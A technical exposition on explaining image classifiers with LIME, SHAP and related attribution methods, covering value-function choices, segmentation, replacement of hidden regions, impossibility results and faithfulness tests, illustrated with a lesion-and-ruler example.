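DeepSHAP combines Shapley values with the backward rules of DeepLIFT. It computes Shapley values separately for each small component of the network, such as an activation function or a maximum operation. It divides each value by the difference between the corresponding input and its average to get a multiplier. It then multiplies these multipliers together from the output back to the pixels, as the chain rule does with derivatives. This treats the network as linear between components.

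Sundararajan and Najmi show that DeepSHAP's scores depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. For example, a network can compute the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with every feature equal to 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. If it first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, DeepSHAP gives the features 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both networks return the same output for every input, and the Shapley values for the whole function are 1/3 each.

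GradientSHAP estimates integrated gradients, averaged over a set of background images. These generally aren't the Shapley values of a game in which regions are either shown or hidden. For the function $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with inputs 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and Najmi calculate integrated gradients of 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

### Which game to play

The axioms apply to whatever value function someone chooses. They don't say what the classifier should receive in place of a hidden region. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, consider this often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based explanation, and describe three common versions:

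$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}), \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of hidden regions. The baseline game fills them from one fixed image $x'$, such as a grey one. The marginal game, often called interventional, fills them from other photographs $X$, regardless of what is visible. The conditional game fills them only with content that fits the visible part. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional game, but to make it computable they assumed features are independent, which turns it into the marginal game.

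Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this shortcut was right and the definition wrong. Their main example carries over to the mole and the ruler. Suppose half of all photographs show a suspicious mole, a ruler appears in exactly those photographs, and the classifier returns 1 for a suspicious mole and 0 otherwise, ignoring the ruler. For a photograph with both, the conditional game gives

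$$v(\varnothing)=0.5, \qquad v(\text{mole})=v(\text{ruler})=v(\text{both})=1,$$

because anyone who sees the ruler can infer the mole. The mole and the ruler therefore get 0.25 each. In the marginal game, showing the ruler alone leaves the average output at 0.5, so the mole gets 0.5 and the ruler gets nothing. A hospital checking for shortcuts would wrongly accuse the classifier if it used the conditional game.

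Their causal argument is that a classifier's inputs cause its output, regardless of how moles and rulers are causally related in the world, so an explanation should show what happens when someone sets some inputs and leaves the others as they usually occur. They also ran experiments on linear models, where the marginal game came closer to the correct attributions. These experiments add little because they define the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly what the marginal game computes for a linear model.

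Sundararajan and Najmi found the same behaviour on real data. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features, and the trained model did not use seven of them. The conditional game still assigned non-zero attributions to those seven, while the baseline game assigned them zero.

The marginal game has a serious problem too, because it combines values that never occur together. Its explanations therefore depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Kumar and colleagues describe this as one side of a catch-22. They cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited it by building models that discriminate on real data but behave fairly on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so KernelSHAP's explanations made the models look fair.

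The conditional game avoids impossible inputs, but its Shapley values depend on which features count as players. In the earlier example with scores from 0.10 to 0.90, if every photograph with the first ruler also had an identical ruler at the opposite edge, counting that ruler as another player would raise the lesion's value from 0.50 to 0.57 and give each ruler about 0.12. Together the rulers would get 0.23, less than the 0.30 that one ruler had, even though the second ruler adds no information.

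Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right game depends on the purpose. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with average values. This lowered the predicted risk much more when the features were ranked by the marginal game than by the conditional one. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it shared credit among correlated genes when the model had picked only one. By this reasoning, a researcher looking for signs of melanoma might prefer the conditional game, while someone auditing a particular melanoma classifier should use the marginal or baseline game.

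*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises another objection. It constructs functions with binary inputs in which irrelevant features score higher than relevant ones. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that fixes the output. The construction treats the features as independent, so the marginal and conditional games coincide and the objection applies to both.

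Researchers still disagree about which game is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal game as dominant in recent work and in the most common software, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional game standard. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a version for tree-based models, use the marginal game by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). So if a paper reports "SHAP values" without further detail, readers can't tell which game it used.

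The conditional game is also hard to estimate for photographs. Averaging the classifier's output over all collected photographs that match the visible regions doesn't work, because no other photograph is likely to match even one region pixel for pixel. Sundararajan and Najmi show that every feature then gets the same attribution, regardless of the model. If the mole photograph scores 0.83, the average photograph scores 0.33 and there are 50 regions, each region gets 0.01. A usable conditional game therefore needs a second model to generate plausible content for the hidden regions, and that model's mistakes also affect the attributions.

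## How segmentation and replacement change the scores

LIME and SHAP require a choice of how to divide the photograph into regions and what to put in place of a hidden region. Users mostly leave both choices to the software's defaults. Changing either one can change which region ranks first, even with the same classifier.

### Cutting a lesion into pieces

Suppose a classifier's score for "malignant" is

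$$f = 0.7\,L + 0.3\,R,$$

where $L$ is 1 if the whole lesion is visible and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is 1 if a ruler is visible and 0 otherwise. The lesion matters more: hiding all of it lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.3, while hiding the ruler lowers it only to 0.7. Assume for now that the replacement removes all trace of whatever it covers, and that the ruler fills one region.

LIME's limit and the Shapley values are both linear in the model, so each term can be scored separately. Both methods give the ruler 0.30. The lesion term works like the shape detector that Garreau and Mardaoui analysed, where each of $p$ pieces gets about $1/2^{p-1}$. Each piece of the lesion therefore gets $0.7/2^{p-1}$ from wide-kernel LIME and an equal share, $0.7/p$, as its Shapley value.

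| Pieces of lesion | LIME, each piece | Shapley value, each piece | Ruler, either method | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Lesion |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Lesion |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.233 | 0.30 | Ruler |
| 4 | 0.0875 | 0.175 | 0.30 | Ruler |

Someone who looks only at the highest-scoring region would conclude that the classifier relies on the lesion if the software split the lesion into two regions, but on the ruler if it split the lesion into three.

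Adding up the pieces' scores solves the problem for SHAP, where the total is always 0.70, but not for LIME. With LIME, four pieces sum to 0.35 and five to only 0.22, which is less than the ruler's score. The reversal can also happen with a classifier that doesn't need the whole lesion. If the classifier's score rose in proportion to how much of the lesion was visible, both methods would give three equal pieces 0.233 each, and the ruler would still rank first.

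Poor segmentation can also hide the ruler's effect. Suppose the software splits the lesion in two and groups the ruler with one half. Both methods then give that region 0.65 and the other half 0.35. The brightest part of the map covers part of the lesion, so a viewer could easily overlook the ruler's contribution.

### Superpixel algorithms

Quickshift, LIME's default, gives users no direct control over the number or size of the regions. Felzenszwalb's algorithm draws boundaries where neighbouring pixels differ strongly, and its regions vary widely in size and shape. SLIC gives more control. It starts from a regular grid of centres and assigns each pixel to the nearest one, using the distance

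$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}.$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance within the image and $S$ is the grid spacing. A larger $m$ gives more weight to position, which makes the regions more compact. Compact watershed treats the image's gradients as a landscape and floods it from chosen starting points, with a penalty that keeps each region compact.

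Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison of these algorithms in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*. They trained a network to recognise malaria in images of single blood cells, and it reached 96% accuracy on test images. They chose 100 infected cells that each had only one visible sign of the parasite, and marked that sign by hand. The network classified 85 of the cells correctly. For those 85, they compared LIME's top region with the hand-marked region using the Jaccard coefficient, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

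| Segmentation | Mean overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The differences are large partly because Schallner and colleagues tuned every algorithm except default quickshift to maximise this same overlap. Tuning quickshift closed about four fifths of the gap between its default version and compact watershed. They also warn that the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Compact watershed produces small, even regions, which suit a small parasite but might fit a large, uneven feature poorly.

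The study shows that a suitable segmentation makes LIME's maps more plausible. It does not test whether they are more faithful, because the human mark only locates the parasite, which may not be what the network used. If the network had relied on a stain at the edge of the cell, tuning the segmentation for overlap with the parasite would have favoured maps that highlight the wrong region.

Default segmentation can also perform poorly on scans. In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) applied several explanation methods to a network that detects brain tumours in MRI slices. LIME divided each slice into about 40 regions on average. The regions were generally larger than the relevant anatomy and did not match anatomical structures, although they occasionally followed part of a tumour's irregular outline. Blake and colleagues suggest using segmentation algorithms made for brain images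 instead.

### Regions drawn by people or foundation models

Another option is to let the user draw the regions. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) describes a tool in which users outline an area by hand or upload a prepared outline. The software then divides the inside and the outside into as many regions as the user requests. In one of the paper's skin photographs, ordinary LIME had cut the lesion into only two parts while dividing the surrounding skin much more finely. In another, where the lesion varied in colour, some regions contained both lesion and healthy skin, which a hand-drawn outline prevents.

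Hryniewska and colleagues also tested how sensitive the maps are to noise by adding increasing amounts of it to ten images of handwritten digits. When the noise was strong, the maps changed less with a fixed outline around the digit than with automatic regions. In a separate study, 20 people tried LIME and LIMEcraft on five non-medical photographs and rated LIMEcraft higher on every question. They especially valued being able to select their own regions.

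However, the user now chooses the number of regions, which affects the ranking. LIMEcraft suggests numbers that keep regions inside and outside the outline similar in size, but users can divide the lesion more finely to see more detail. In the example above, dividing the lesion into three pieces instead of two would move the ruler to first place. Hryniewska and colleagues also warn that people do not mark what they do not expect to matter. A dermatologist who carefully outlines a mole may leave the ruler as part of a large region of skin, or miss a second lesion.

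LIMEcraft also lets users edit a region instead of hiding it, for example by changing its colour or shape. In one test, recolouring a mole changed the classifier's top prediction from melanocytic nevus (a common mole) at 55% to benign keratosis at 99.8%. Hiding the mole could not have shown this effect of colour. But the test used a single photograph, and the classifier was only 65% accurate across seven classes.

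Foundation models, large models trained on broad data for use in many tasks, can outline objects automatically. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which uses one such model, Segment Anything, to produce the regions. Segment Anything produces overlapping outlines at several scales, such as those of a car and its doors. DSEG-LIME discards outlines smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, with each part below the object that contains it. It then assigns leftover pixels to the nearest region and runs LIME on the largest objects. Users can then split the highest-scoring objects into their parts and run LIME again.

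Knab and colleagues compared the method with four standard algorithms on 100 ImageNet photographs, adjusting the algorithms to give similar numbers of regions. Each explanation had at most three regions. They counted how often hiding those regions changed the predicted class, and how often showing only those regions preserved it. They also asked 87 online participants to rate explanations of 20 of the photographs from 1 to 5.

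| Segmentation | Hiding the explanation changed the class | Showing only the explanation kept the class | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSEG-LIME | 72 | 77 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 2.59 |

The first two columns measure the classifier's behaviour, so they are better evidence of faithfulness than overlap with a human mark. DSEG-LIME did far better in the first column but about the same as SLIC and watershed in the second. One likely reason is that a segment that follows an object's outline covers all the evidence in the object, whereas smaller superpixels leave some of it visible. DSEG-LIME's explanations were also somewhat larger (a compactness score of 0.17, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the others), and hiding more of a photograph is more likely to change its predicted class. The ratings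 measure how convincing people found the maps.

In the lesion-and-ruler example, the lesion would score 0.70 if a segmentation model outlined it as one object. If the user then asked for more detail and the software split the lesion into three parts, the ruler would rank first. The method also depends on a model that can find the relevant objects. Knab and colleagues warn that DSEG-LIME may do worse than ordinary superpixels where finding meaningful regions takes specialist knowledge. For example, an atypical pigment network may have no clear outline for a general-purpose model to find.

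*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares segmentation strategies for LIME on classifiers of document images, in which the relevant content may be lines of text or blank space rather than objects.

### What to put in place of a hidden region

Most image classifiers cannot accept an image with a missing part, so explanation methods have to simulate removing it. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, differ in three choices: how they remove features, which model output they examine, and how they summarise each feature's effect. These choices are independent, so SHAP's way of averaging can be combined with LIME's way of replacing missing regions, for example. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing choices in this way.

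A companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), points out that each of these methods uses a set function, like the value function $v$ in SHAP. Segmentation determines which combinations of regions exist, and replacement determines the score of each combination. LIME and SHAP only summarise these scores, so a better summary cannot correct a poor choice of replacement.

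LIME by default replaces a region with its mean colour, which can leave a uniform region almost unchanged. Suppose the lesion consists of three evenly dark pieces. Filling each with its own mean colour barely changes the lesion, so all three pieces score zero. The ruler's black marks blur into grey, so the ruler still scores 0.30 and is the only region with a nonzero score. If one of the three pieces were mottled and the classifier needed its texture, that piece would score the full 0.70 and the two uniform pieces would score zero, even though the classifier needs all three.

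The same effect occurs with Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector. A region whose mean colour is bright enough to satisfy the detector gets a coefficient of about zero in the wide-kernel limit, because the detector responds the same whether LIME keeps the region or replaces it with its mean colour. The halving rule therefore counts only regions where the replacement makes the detector fail.

Texture does not always prevent the problem. If a linear classifier gives every pixel in region $j$ the same weight $\lambda$, the region's coefficient is

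$$\beta_j = \lambda \sum_{u \in J_j} (x_u - \bar x_j) = 0,$$

because differences from the mean always add up to zero. Here $\bar x_j$ is the region's mean value. A classifier that responds to the average darkness of a lesion would therefore give it a score of zero under mean replacement, however mottled the lesion was and however large the weight. Superpixel algorithms make matters worse, since they group similar pixels. The better they do this, the less the mean colour removes.

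On medical scans, this can affect much of the image. Blake and colleagues found that mean replacement produced altered copies that differed little from one another, probably because MRI images are so uniform. They describe this replacement as not clinically meaningful.

A fixed replacement colour avoids the problem only where the image isn't already that colour. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's tests, a linear model gave large weights to a corner of a handwritten digit image, but the corner's coefficient was zero because both the corner and the replacement were black. The same could happen on a chest X-ray, where air looks almost black.

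### Grey patches and blur

Grey or black patches remove more than a mean colour does, but they produce images unlike any in the training data, so the classifier may react to the patches themselves. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives the example of a photograph that a network labelled "freight car" with a probability of 0.83. Covering part of the car with grey lowered this to 0.39. Leaving the car visible and greying out parts of the background lowered it to 0.003. It seems unlikely that the background was that much more important than the car.

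They also examined 100,000 altered copies that LIME made from 200 photographs. For about 20.5% of them, the network's top answer was one of three classes, jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom), apparently because the patches formed a puzzle-like pattern. A LIME coefficient fitted to such copies partly measures how much the picture resembles a puzzle.

As an extreme case, suppose a classifier returns 1 for an intact photograph and 0 for any copy with a grey patch, and that the photograph has three regions: a lesion, a ruler and plain skin. Each region then has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the plain skin scores as high as the lesion. Real classifiers are less sensitive to grey patches, but Agarwal and Nguyen found that on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a grey square placed entirely outside the object's bounding box still changed the class probability by 0.09 on average. The change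 was 0.04 when they filled the square with realistic content.

Blurring creates fewer artificial edges, but it removes less evidence. Agarwal and Nguyen removed the bird from each of 1,000 photographs in four ways, then used a standard network to classify the species.

| What replaced the bird | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blurred copy | 26.4% |
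| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring left the bird's shape visible. Grey removed the colours and markings but left a silhouette. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but it isn't necessarily the best replacement, because a classifier can also fail when a picture is unlike any it was trained on.

In another test, they blurred 2,000 photographs completely. The network still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for guessing among 1,000 classes. When blur is the replacement, SHAP gives no credit to evidence that survives full blurring, because that evidence is already in the score from which the attributions start. Blurring a mole would erase the fine lines of a pigment network but keep the overall colour, so the map would mostly reflect the lines even if the classifier used both.

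Users also have to choose the amount of blur. Blake and colleagues used a blur window of 64 by 64 pixels for SHAP on the brain scans. In a small check, they found that no single size worked best and that different sizes gave different maps, some of them empty. For some scans, no altered copy changed the classification, and SHAP gave every part of the image a score of zero. Such an empty map does not mean that the network used nothing in the scan.

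### Generated content

To avoid both silhouettes and grey patches, Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainting network to three explanation methods, including LIME, and left the rest of each method unchanged. They called their version of LIME "LIME-G".

LIME-G did somewhat better on most measures. The error in locating the main object of an ImageNet photograph fell from 28.1% to 26.6%. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the class probability falls. The score on this test improved from 0.136 to 0.117 (lower is better). The two methods were about equal on a third measure, which tests whether the network still recognises the highest-scoring patch when shown only that patch.

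The evidence for greater faithfulness is modest. Testing whether a map locates the object measures only plausibility, since the network might rely on the background. The deletion test examines the network's behaviour, but it sets the removed pixels to zero, which creates the kind of unnatural image that inpainting is supposed to avoid. LIME-G's maps were more consistent on average across runs with different random masks, but ordinary LIME was often more consistent for birds and medium-sized objects.

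Inpainting also adds time. It took about 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor and 1.5 seconds on an ordinary one. LIME makes 1,000 copies of each photograph by default, so filling them one at a time adds more than three minutes per photograph on a graphics processor and about 25 minutes on an ordinary one.

More fundamentally, the inpainter's assumptions affect the scores. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter could usually replace a bird with plausible background, but when they removed the background instead, the inpainter filled the gap with feathers and beaks. LIME hides about half of the regions at once, so an inpainter often has to work from an incomplete picture.

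For skin photographs, the outcome depends on whether the inpainter paints healthy skin or another lesion. Suppose the lesion in the earlier example is a single region. Three inpainters that all produce realistic pictures could give very different Shapley values:

| What the inpainter paints where the lesion was | Lesion | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Always healthy skin | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A lesion if the ruler is visible, otherwise healthy skin | 0.35 | 0.65 |
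| Always a lesion | 0 | 0.30 |

In all three cases, the inpainter fills the ruler's region with plain skin. The second case could occur if rulers appeared mainly beside suspicious lesions in the inpainter's training data. Showing the ruler then makes the inpainter restore the lesion too, so the ruler ranks first even though the lesion has not been split into several regions. The third case is a real possibility for an inpainter trained on dermatoscope photographs, since nearly all of them show a lesion.

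The second inpainter corresponds to the conditional game, which Covert and colleagues favour because it is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But for auditing a classifier, an inpainter that reliably paints healthy skin is more useful, even though it ignores how often rulers and lesions appear together. Users can check which kind they have by looking at some filled copies before running the explanation.

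## What a high score says about the model

"This region scored high, so the model relies on it" can be mistaken even with sensible regions and a realistic replacement, partly because the sentence has several meanings. It can be a summary of how the classifier's output varied over a set of altered images, a prediction of what will happen to the output if the region changes, or a claim about how the classifier reaches its answer.

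Whether the summary from LIME or SHAP also predicts the effect of covering a region depends on the classifier. In the earlier example with a lesion and a ruler, the ruler had a SHAP value of 0.30 for both classifiers, but covering it lowered one classifier's score by 0.50 and the other's by 0.30. Even the sign can mislead, as it did for the sickness score. Occlusion gets the effect of covering the ruler right because it measures that change directly, but it doesn't show what happens if someone blurs the ruler or paints skin over it.

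A claim about how a model reasons needs more evidence than any model-agnostic method can supply. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's outputs, so two networks that return the same output for every image get the same maps, however differently they work inside.

A region can also affect the output without containing any sign of disease. Suppose a network corrects for lighting by subtracting the measured darkness of the skin beside a lesion from that of the lesion. The lesion measures $d + l$, where $d$ is its true darkness and $l$ is the effect of the light, and the skin measures $l$, so the network returns $d$. In a brightly lit photograph with $d = 0.6$ and $l = -0.4$, the lesion measures 0.2 and the skin −0.4. If both measurements average zero over all photographs, the marginal version of SHAP gives the lesion 0.2 and the skin 0.4.

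So the skin scores twice as high as the lesion, although the skin's darkness has no statistical association with the diagnosis. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* cites proofs by Wilming and colleagues that Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients all give suppressors non-zero scores, and presents this as a problem with the methods. But the score is correct about what the classifier uses, because the network does use the skin, though it would be a mistake to treat the skin as suspicious.

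### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that attributions can be no better than guesses as predictions of a model's behaviour. Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, measured here from the model's average or baseline output:

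$$\sum_j \phi_j(f) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Linearity is the additivity axiom extended to weighted sums of models. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of models, in which a model's behavior near the input can be offset by its behavior elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Three models with a single feature show the problem. The feature is the darkness of a region, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1 over all photographs and is 0.8 in the photograph being explained. Model A outputs the darkness itself. Model B outputs 0 up to a darkness of 0.24, rises in a straight line to 1 at a darkness of 0.6, and then falls to 0.6 at full darkness. Model C outputs 0 up to a darkness of 0.15, rises to 0.8 at a darkness of 0.6, and stays there.

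| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at darkness 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Output at darkness 0.8 (the photograph) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Output at darkness 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Average output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, so every complete method gives an attribution of 0.3 for all three models. But slightly darkening the region raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged.

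Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether darkening the region would raise the score, and answers "yes" with probability $q$ when the attribution is 0.3. The answer is right with probability $q$ for A and $1-q$ for B. These probabilities add up to 1, the same total as for a coin toss that ignores the model. In general, a test's sensitivity is its chance of answering "yes" when the correct answer is "yes", and its specificity is its chance of answering "no" when the correct answer is "no". Bilodeau and colleagues show that in a rich enough class, no rule for interpreting complete and linear attributions can guarantee a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1.

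This is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that trained classifiers resemble B as often as they resemble A. Someone who already knew the model was linear could also work out the slope from the attribution. The result concerns behaviour near the input, such as whether the output depends on a feature there or which small change would alter a decision, so it doesn't affect the attribution's summary of how the model responds to masked images.

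They advise defining the task first and then querying the model directly. For example, a hospital that worries about rulers can take 200 photographs with rulers, paint skin over each ruler and compare the scores, which takes 400 model runs. Some tasks need many more runs. One of the paper's direct approaches used about 20,000, compared with LIME's default of 1,000 for one photograph. The hospital must also suspect the ruler before it can run the test, and a heat map can help raise that suspicion.

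### Whether the theorem covers LIME

LIME is linear in the model but not complete, because its coefficients need not add up to the change in the output. The theorem therefore doesn't cover it, and the paper's appendix lists it among the methods that lack the required properties. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested LIME on images, its results were still close to random guessing.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME, but very different classifiers can still share a LIME explanation. With 50 regions, LIME reduces about $10^{15}$ possible outputs to 50 coefficients and an intercept. The two lesion-and-ruler classifiers, for example, have the same wide-kernel LIME coefficients as well as the same SHAP values.

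Checking how well the surrogate fits helps somewhat. For the classifier without a joint effect, the surrogate reproduces all four outputs exactly, so its coefficients predict what hiding a region will do. For the other classifier, the surrogate is off by 0.10 on each image and explains 89% of the variance in the outputs. Many users would accept that fit, but hiding the ruler in the intact photograph lowers the output by 0.50, while the coefficient predicts a drop of only 0.30.

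### When an explanation narrows down the possible models

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation tells its recipient anything new about a model. They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the recipient considers possible. Learning the prediction for an input $x_0$ leaves only the models that agree with it, and learning the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ rules out more:

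$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}.$$

They call the explanation informative if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ has a lower Rademacher complexity than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Rademacher complexity measures how well the models in a class can fit random labels. An uninformative explanation may rule out some models, but the remaining ones can fit arbitrary labels on other inputs as well as before.

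By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can have a separate tiny leaf for each of any number of other inputs, with any output, without changing those SHAP values. A tree of limited depth has too few leaves to do this. SHAP is informative for such a tree because the SHAP values reveal its average output, which restricts what it can return elsewhere.

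The results for gradients are similar. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the recipient knows that the gradient is bounded and changes slowly. A bounded gradient also becomes informative if the developer certifies how much it can vary within a given distance of the input.

Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions are meaningless for auditing unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. That seems too strong for image classifiers. Their analysis concerns tabular data, and an explanation that is uninformative in their sense still describes the outputs it was computed from. They also treat LIME only as an approximation to the gradient, whereas LIME for images hides about half the regions at a time and measures something different. But background knowledge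 still matters for images, because the same map justifies more conclusions about a model known to be smooth than about one that could be any function. Developers can also build models to mislead such explanations, as *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out.

### Explanatory inversion

In the preprint *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspect that LIME and SHAP justify a prediction after the fact, by highlighting whatever correlates with the output instead of what produced it. They call this explanatory inversion.

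In their image experiment, they trained a small convolutional network to tell circles from squares in 32 × 32 pixel images. After training, they added a bright pixel to the top-left corner of every test image that showed a square. The network had never learned to use this pixel, so they argue that a good explanation should ignore it. They scored each method by combining $R$, the correlation between changes in the attributions and changes in the output, with a faithfulness measure $F$:

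$$F = \frac{\sum_j \phi_j\,|f(x)-f(x_{-j})|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}, \qquad \text{inversion} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}}.$$

Both measures are averages over the test images. Adding the pixel raised the inversion score from 46.4% to 62.8% for SHAP and from 53.8% to 62.1% for LIME.

These figures are hard to interpret because the measure depends on how much the model's output changes when one region is hidden, as well as on the quality of the explanation. Suppose only one region of a photograph matters, hiding it lowers the score by 0.31, and a map correctly assigns it all the importance. Then $F$ is 0.31, and the inversion score is 49% even if $R$ is zero. The measure also penalizes a high $R$, although attributions should change when the output does.

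The bright pixel is also an imperfect test. A convolutional network applies the same learned filters everywhere, so a new bright spot can affect its output even if no training image had one. If hiding the pixel never changed the output, its exact Shapley value would be zero. Any credit it receives must therefore come from a real effect on the output for some of the altered images or from estimation error, not from reasoning backwards from the output.

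Their remedy shrinks attributions that vary when small changes to the input leave the prediction the same. It lowered SHAP's inversion score on the original images from 46.4% to 14.4%. They also claim that it consistently makes methods less sensitive to the added feature, but their results contradict this. For LIME on the image network, the increase caused by the pixel was 8.3 percentage points without the remedy and 9.9 with it.

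### Deletion and insertion tests

A more common way to check faithfulness is to hide or reveal regions in the order the map ranks them and track the classifier's score. The deletion test, which Agarwal and Nguyen used on LIME-G, removes the regions and can be summarised by the average score as they disappear, where a low average is better. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals the regions in the same order, so a high average is better.

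The map that is best on one test may not be best on the other. For the earlier classifier $f = 0.7L + 0.3R$, SHAP ranks the ruler first when the lesion is cut into three pieces. An alternative map ranks one piece of the lesion first, then the ruler, then the other two pieces.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Average | Scores during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler, then the three pieces | 1, 0.7, 0, 0, 0 | 0.34 | 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 1 | 0.38 |
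| One piece, ruler, other two pieces | 1, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.26 | 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3, 1 | 0.32 |

The alternative map scores better on the deletion test because the classifier can't detect the lesion if any piece is missing. SHAP's map scores better on the insertion test because one piece of the lesion doesn't raise the classifier's score without the others. Both results are valid, since deletion measures which regions are necessary for the classifier's score and insertion measures which are enough to raise it.

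Both tests also need a replacement for the hidden regions, so they have the same problem with unrealistic masked images. If they use the same replacement as the explanation, they can give a wrong explanation a high score. With mean-colour replacement, the evenly dark lesion in the earlier example scored zero and the ruler 0.30. In a deletion test with the same replacement, the scores are 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, so the map gets the best possible result even though the classifier depends mostly on the lesion. Painting healthy skin over the lesion instead would reveal the mistake, so a fair test should use at least one replacement that the explanation didn't use.

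In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tried a gentler replacement on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They replaced the highest-scoring 1% of data points with values interpolated from their neighbours plus a little noise, and repeated this 30 times. This avoids the abrupt gaps a fixed value would leave, and it revealed differences between attribution methods. But the result still depends on how well the interpolated values remove the evidence, because a smooth curve across a gap can preserve part of a wave's shape, much as blur preserves the outline of a bird.

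### Unstable and conflicting maps

Two maps of the same photograph can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, such as the random choice of masks. For wide-kernel LIME with $n$ masks, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the surrogate's errors. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and the default 1,000 masks, this is about 0.013.

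Whether that matters depends on how much the true coefficients differ between regions. Two runs will have a correlation of about 0.94 if the coefficients' standard deviation is 0.05, but only about 0.38 if it is 0.01, in which case most of what a viewer sees in the map is noise. Using 10,000 masks would raise the lower correlation to about 0.86. Splitting an image into many small regions tends to shrink the coefficients, so a number of masks that is ample for a coarse map can be far too small for a fine one.

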